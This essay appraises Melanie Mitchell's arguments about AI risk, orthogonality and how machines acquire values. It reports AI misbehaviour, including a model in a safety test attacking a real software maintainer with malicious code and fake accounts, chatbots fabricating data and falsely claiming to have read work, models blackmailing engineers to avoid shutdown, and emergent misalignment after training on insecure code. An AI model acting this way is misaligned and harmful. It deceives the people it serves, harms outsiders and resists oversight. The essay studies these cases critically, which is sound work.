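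The fake accounts are a problem for Mitchell's bet. Inventing people to put pressure on a stranger requires some idea of how strangers respond to pressure. Mythos 5 had enough social knowledge to try this, but that knowledge did not restrain its pursuit of the goal.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test to examine a possible excuse, that the model took the maintainer for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 did often reason that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was notably worse in Mythos 5.

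This looks a lot like the gap between knowing and caring, but a model that answers a direct question correctly may still fail to use that answer in the middle of a long task, as people do when they are absorbed in something. Mitchell could call this another case of jagged intelligence, in which case "it knew" gives the model too much credit. But she expected competence to bring restraint with it, and on either reading, competence came first here. The model did stay within the exercise in the other 34 runs, though.

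The result also gives some support to Barnett. If a model answers, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, then a system that asked this before each risky action could stop some attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues give a reason not to rely on this too heavily: models that justify their actions with invalid reasons could be harder to monitor. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

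Three years earlier, Mitchell had corrected a well-known story of this kind. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into it and told The Hub that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even access the web. A person had suggested hiring a worker and had typed everything in. She was right about that story, but her correction doesn't apply to the AISI test, where the model had internet access and nobody had told it to target the maintainer.

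### Does it help if the machine wants nothing?

Mitchell's 2025 column for *Science*, *Why AI chatbots lie to us*, begins with a colleague who asked Claude to collect some data from a website. Claude wrote a program to download the data and delivered perfectly formatted but invented results. When he asked why, it apologized profusely, explained that the website didn't provide the data he wanted, and said that it should never present fabricated data as real. Claude could state the rule it had just broken, as Mythos 5 could say that an attack would do harm. Mitchell also describes a writer who asked ChatGPT which of her pieces to send to a literary agent. It praised them all warmly in general terms, and when she asked whether it had read them, it assured her that it had read every word.

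Mitchell doesn't think behaviour like this reveals a hidden will. She writes in The Yale Review that a language model has no conception of itself and "no self-generated desires or motivations". It learned to continue human text, which includes many lies and apologies, and companies then trained it to be friendly and encouraging. Neither kind of training gives it a grounded connection to truth or falsity. If this is right, the chatbot that invented the data wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and its apology didn't express remorse.

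If a system merely produces whatever fits the situation, it has no secret plan to protect from one conversation to the next, and better training might cure its bad habits one by one. But the software maintainer still had to deal with malicious code and fake accounts, whether or not any system wanted to send them. In the 2019 op-ed, Mitchell also relied on the machine's own values to stop it from going too far, and a machine without desires or concern for consequences has no such values.

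Mitchell worries that people who picture AI as a "rogue" agent will call for aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power used in training, instead of regulation like that for medical devices or cars. That kind of regulation is stricter than it sounds, because regulators assess whether a medical device harms people, regardless of intent. AISI now takes much the same approach to its own tests, requiring a test environment to prevent a model from causing harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

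## Can intelligence be separated from goals and values?

Near the end of her Quanta Magazine essay, Mitchell raises what she calls a more fundamental problem. She writes that alignment researchers imagine a machine that has become superintelligent without any goals of its own and is "waiting for goals to be inserted by humans". She sees nothing in current psychology or neuroscience to support this. The argument takes up one paragraph of the essay, but she had made it at greater length the year before.

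### Minds with bodies

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, the last of which is that intelligence is all in the brain. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists began to model the mind as a computer that processes information, with the body serving only for input and output. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Neural networks later replaced their approach, but researchers kept the assumption that intelligence doesn't need a body. Mitchell compares these networks to a brain in a vat. She comments "No body needed!" on a philosopher's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

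Her evidence against the assumption comes from research on embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found rich links between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control sensing and movement. Linguists point to everyday physical metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea. Mitchell takes these findings to support the view in her 2019 op-ed that intelligence is bound up with other attributes, including emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy. She says it is "not at all clear" that anyone could separate them. At the end of the paper she is more cautious than in the essay, listing how far they can be separated as an open question.

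Eevee (2021), who shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, accepts some of this but thinks it shows at most that a mind without a body would be harder to build. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". If it means that knowledge combines several senses, he argued, some AI systems already learned from images and text together. If it means that thought involves perception and action, reinforcement learning systems have both. Ngo found it plausible that advanced AIs would have emotions, cultural biases and a sense of self. But he wrote that sociopaths have all of these too, and we wouldn't want them to have superhuman intelligence.

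Developments since then have supported Ngo's view that intelligence doesn't require a body. Language models have no bodies, and they now solve research problems in mathematics. This doesn't settle whether intelligence can exist without goals and values, the part of Mitchell's argument that matters for alignment.

### Possible, likely or made to order

Mitchell's objection conflates three claims about a superintelligence with an inhuman goal: that such a mind is possible, that it is likely, and that engineers could give it any goal they chose. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that such a mind is possible. In her 2021 paper, Mitchell quotes him as saying that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", without the "in principle" and the two uses of "more or less" that limit the thesis in his 2012 paper. In her Quanta essay, she quotes the full version but argues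 against it as if it were a forecast.

Evidence from human beings can hardly show that a mind with inserted goals is impossible. A horse's lungs, heart and legs form a tightly integrated system, but a car has none of them and goes faster. Psychologists study people and animals, so they would have found no support for such a mind even if someone could build one.

A chess program seems to be a simple counterexample to Mitchell's view. Its programmer can change the scoring rule so that it tries to lose, and with enough training it will become expert at losing. Mitchell has a fair reply, because another of the four fallacies she identifies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Skill can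 be separated from goals in chess, but this may not be true of general intelligence.

Mitchell's evidence is relevant to what is likely, especially if engineers build machines that learn from people. But it supports the view that an intelligent mind needs some goals and feelings of its own, and it is much weaker evidence about which ones. Some of the attributes on her list aren't reassuring. A machine with a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy might object to being switched off, and Eevee similarly argues that emotions could increase the risk.

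On whether engineers could choose the goal, Mitchell is probably right that they could not easily do so. Her critics agree with her.

### Two stories about paperclips

One reply to the essay from the alignment side, in 2023, was that warnings about AI don't assume people can insert any goal they like, and that much of the danger is that nobody knows how to insert one. On this view, Mitchell also gets the paperclip story wrong, because her version matches the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which misunderstands the original idea.

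In the familiar version of the paperclip story, people ask a machine for paperclips and get far too many. In another version, engineers try to train a machine to do something sensible, but it ends up pursuing paperclips instead. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its behaviour on the training tasks. Because these adjustments depend only on behaviour, the network can acquire any goal that produces behaviour as good as the intended goal would during training. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and produced creatures that want sugar and sex. Those desires served that purpose well enough until people invented sweets and contraception.

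A trained machine might likewise acquire the goal of producing something that happened to accompany success in training. With enough power, it would make as much of that thing as possible, and the result might look as pointless to us as paperclips. People who prefer this version of the scenario sometimes refer to "tiny molecular squiggles" instead of paperclips, because nobody would ask for squiggles. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has a similar difficulty, since observation alone can't show whether someone walks to a café for the coffee or the barista.

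According to *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky regrets his original wording because it led to the common version. The original may not have been clear. In a March 2003 message that some readers treat as the source of the example, he described an intelligence devoted to making infinitely many paperclips, and remarked that this seems stupid to us only because of our full moral architecture. He didn't explain how the machine came by its goal. Mitchell can hardly be blamed for using the version in the field's best-known book, but she was wrong to present it as the field's general view.

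Mitchell and this critic therefore agree that nobody can simply insert a goal into a machine. Mitchell infers that the machine would acquire its goals through an upbringing, as we do, so she finds the paperclip scenario implausible. The critic concludes instead that it would end up with a goal nobody chose. Which of them is right depends on how a machine's goals form and whether intelligence would correct a bad one.

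### Would an intelligent machine question its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for existential risk depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (the human kind and more of it) in the first and instrumental intelligence (skill at finding the means to a given goal) in the second. If the meaning changes in this way, the conclusion doesn't follow.

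They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, in this case general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. Someone raised to count grains of sand, for example, could come to see that as a waste of a life. A mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same, so it is no longer clear that such a mind is compatible with every possible goal.

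If "intelligence" instead means instrumental intelligence, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, already has it at a superhuman level. AlphaGo is harmless because its calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to take into account things outside the game that affect its chances of winning, such as its electricity supply. Müller and Cannon count this ability as part of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

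Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. The argument for existential risk requires that the program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". If the program can work out what is relevant to winning, they see no reason why it would not also ask whether winning matters.

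They accept that a very capable instrumental system could still do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says a superintelligence could certainly reflect on its goals, because by definition it would surpass us at that too. He leaves open how often it would do so, but mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead it to change its goals.

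A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The machine agrees because switching would now lead to more paperclips.

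He also answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by saying that the program can consider any thought that we can, but won't necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, and the program's intelligence would lead it to reject that claim too.

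This works only if "better" has no meaning independent of the machine's goal. Häggström admits that his argument would mostly fail if an objective morality existed, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover it, and knowing it compelled such a mind to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Someone who gave each an independent 50% chance would give all three together a 12.5% chance, which would leave most of the risk in place. Humans might be in danger even from a machine that acted on an objective morality, because a morality that required as much pleasure as possible might favour replacing human beings with matter arranged to feel more of it.

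Häggström's reply shows that the argument for existential risk can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. But the argument also assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which he partly concedes is a weakness. A machine with one clear goal has a reason to protect it, but people mostly don't have such a goal, and Häggström describes how they try out different purposes and let others influence them. He attributes this to confusion and thinks a superintelligence would know what it wants. If trained machines turn out to be similarly muddled, his argument would apply to them less well, and Mitchell's comparison with human development would be more useful.

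### How models acquire values

Experiments on language models suggest that they can acquire values that nobody tried to give them. Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that companies had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to behave in toxic ways when people asked them about unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from China. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes this experiment and builds on it.

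Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code requested for educational purposes, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the change. Perhaps the models were influenced by what the code implied about the programmer. Adding a security flaw to a stranger's software without telling them suggests carelessness or malice, but showing students the same flaw does not.

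A critic of Mitchell can point out that engineers accidentally produced a broad change in the model's values by training it on data about something else. Mitchell can point out that those values were connected to what the model had learned about people and their reasons for doing things, and didn't behave like a separate part that could be swapped without affecting the rest. But this integration didn't protect the model from acquiring bad values, and may have helped them to spread.

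Good values learned in one setting can also carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a problem Anthropic had found a year earlier, when models from several companies misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

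Drilling the model on the right response worked less well than teaching it to think about other people's problems, which fits the view that values have to grow out of understanding. But the weak result of the drilling is worrying, because the good behavior it taught spread little beyond the training data, whereas the bad behavior taught in the insecure-code experiment spread far beyond it.

### Does this count as an upbringing?

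Mitchell expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its goals through "its own social and cultural upbringing". Language models learn from an enormous record of people explaining, arguing, praising and scolding, and companies then reward some of the models' responses over others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) resembles advice to parents in that it generally prefers "cultivating good values and judgment" to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does set. Mitchell's 2021 paper approvingly quotes Alan Turing's proposal to simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's, so she has no objection in principle to educating a machine.

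Training seems to give a language model a cultural upbringing but hardly a social one. A child depends on particular people for years, wants things from them, and finds out what happens when she hurts them. A language model first learns to continue text written by good and dishonest people alike, and its makers then try to give it one character. That text records what people value, but learning from it doesn't make the model need their company or fear losing their trust.

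The results are also much easier to alter. Few people would become generally unpleasant after learning to write bad code, but some language models did after being trained on it. Mitchell was right that engineers would not simply write a goal into a general-purpose system, and that its values would depend heavily on human culture. But this doesn't justify the reassurance she drew from it, because a machine's training can go wrong in ways that a child's upbringing normally doesn't, and its makers may not notice until the machine is in use.

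### Does a theory have to come first?

Mitchell ends by calling for a broad scientific theory of intelligence, without which "we cannot even define the problem". This goes too far, because the researchers who ran the experiments on insecure code and ethical dilemmas had no such theory, yet they could define what they meant by bad behaviour, produce it and sometimes reduce it.

Her 2021 paper better explains how theory and practice fit together. It quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who in 1977 compared AI to medieval alchemy, with researchers pouring substances together to see what would happen. Winograd added that the alchemists' experience gave others the data to develop chemistry. If he was right, researchers shouldn't wait for a theory before they work on alignment, because that work may lead to the theory.

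Russell's rule about when to start worrying also depends on the time available. Mitchell's 2019 forecast allowed time for a long scientific programme before any superintelligence arrived. AI is now so capable that relying on having that much time would be reckless. In 2021, a commenter under Eevee's post complained that sceptics such as Mitchell gave no numbers to compare with the forecasts they disputed.

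There is still a good reason to want the theory Mitchell demands, and it is most persuasive if the danger she doubts is real. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and they learned a great deal from boilers that exploded. Each explosion killed only people nearby, so others could use what they learned to build better boilers. If Russell is right about superintelligence, a single failure might leave no chance to correct it, and trial and error on weaker systems could not fully replace an understanding of why a machine's values hold or break down.
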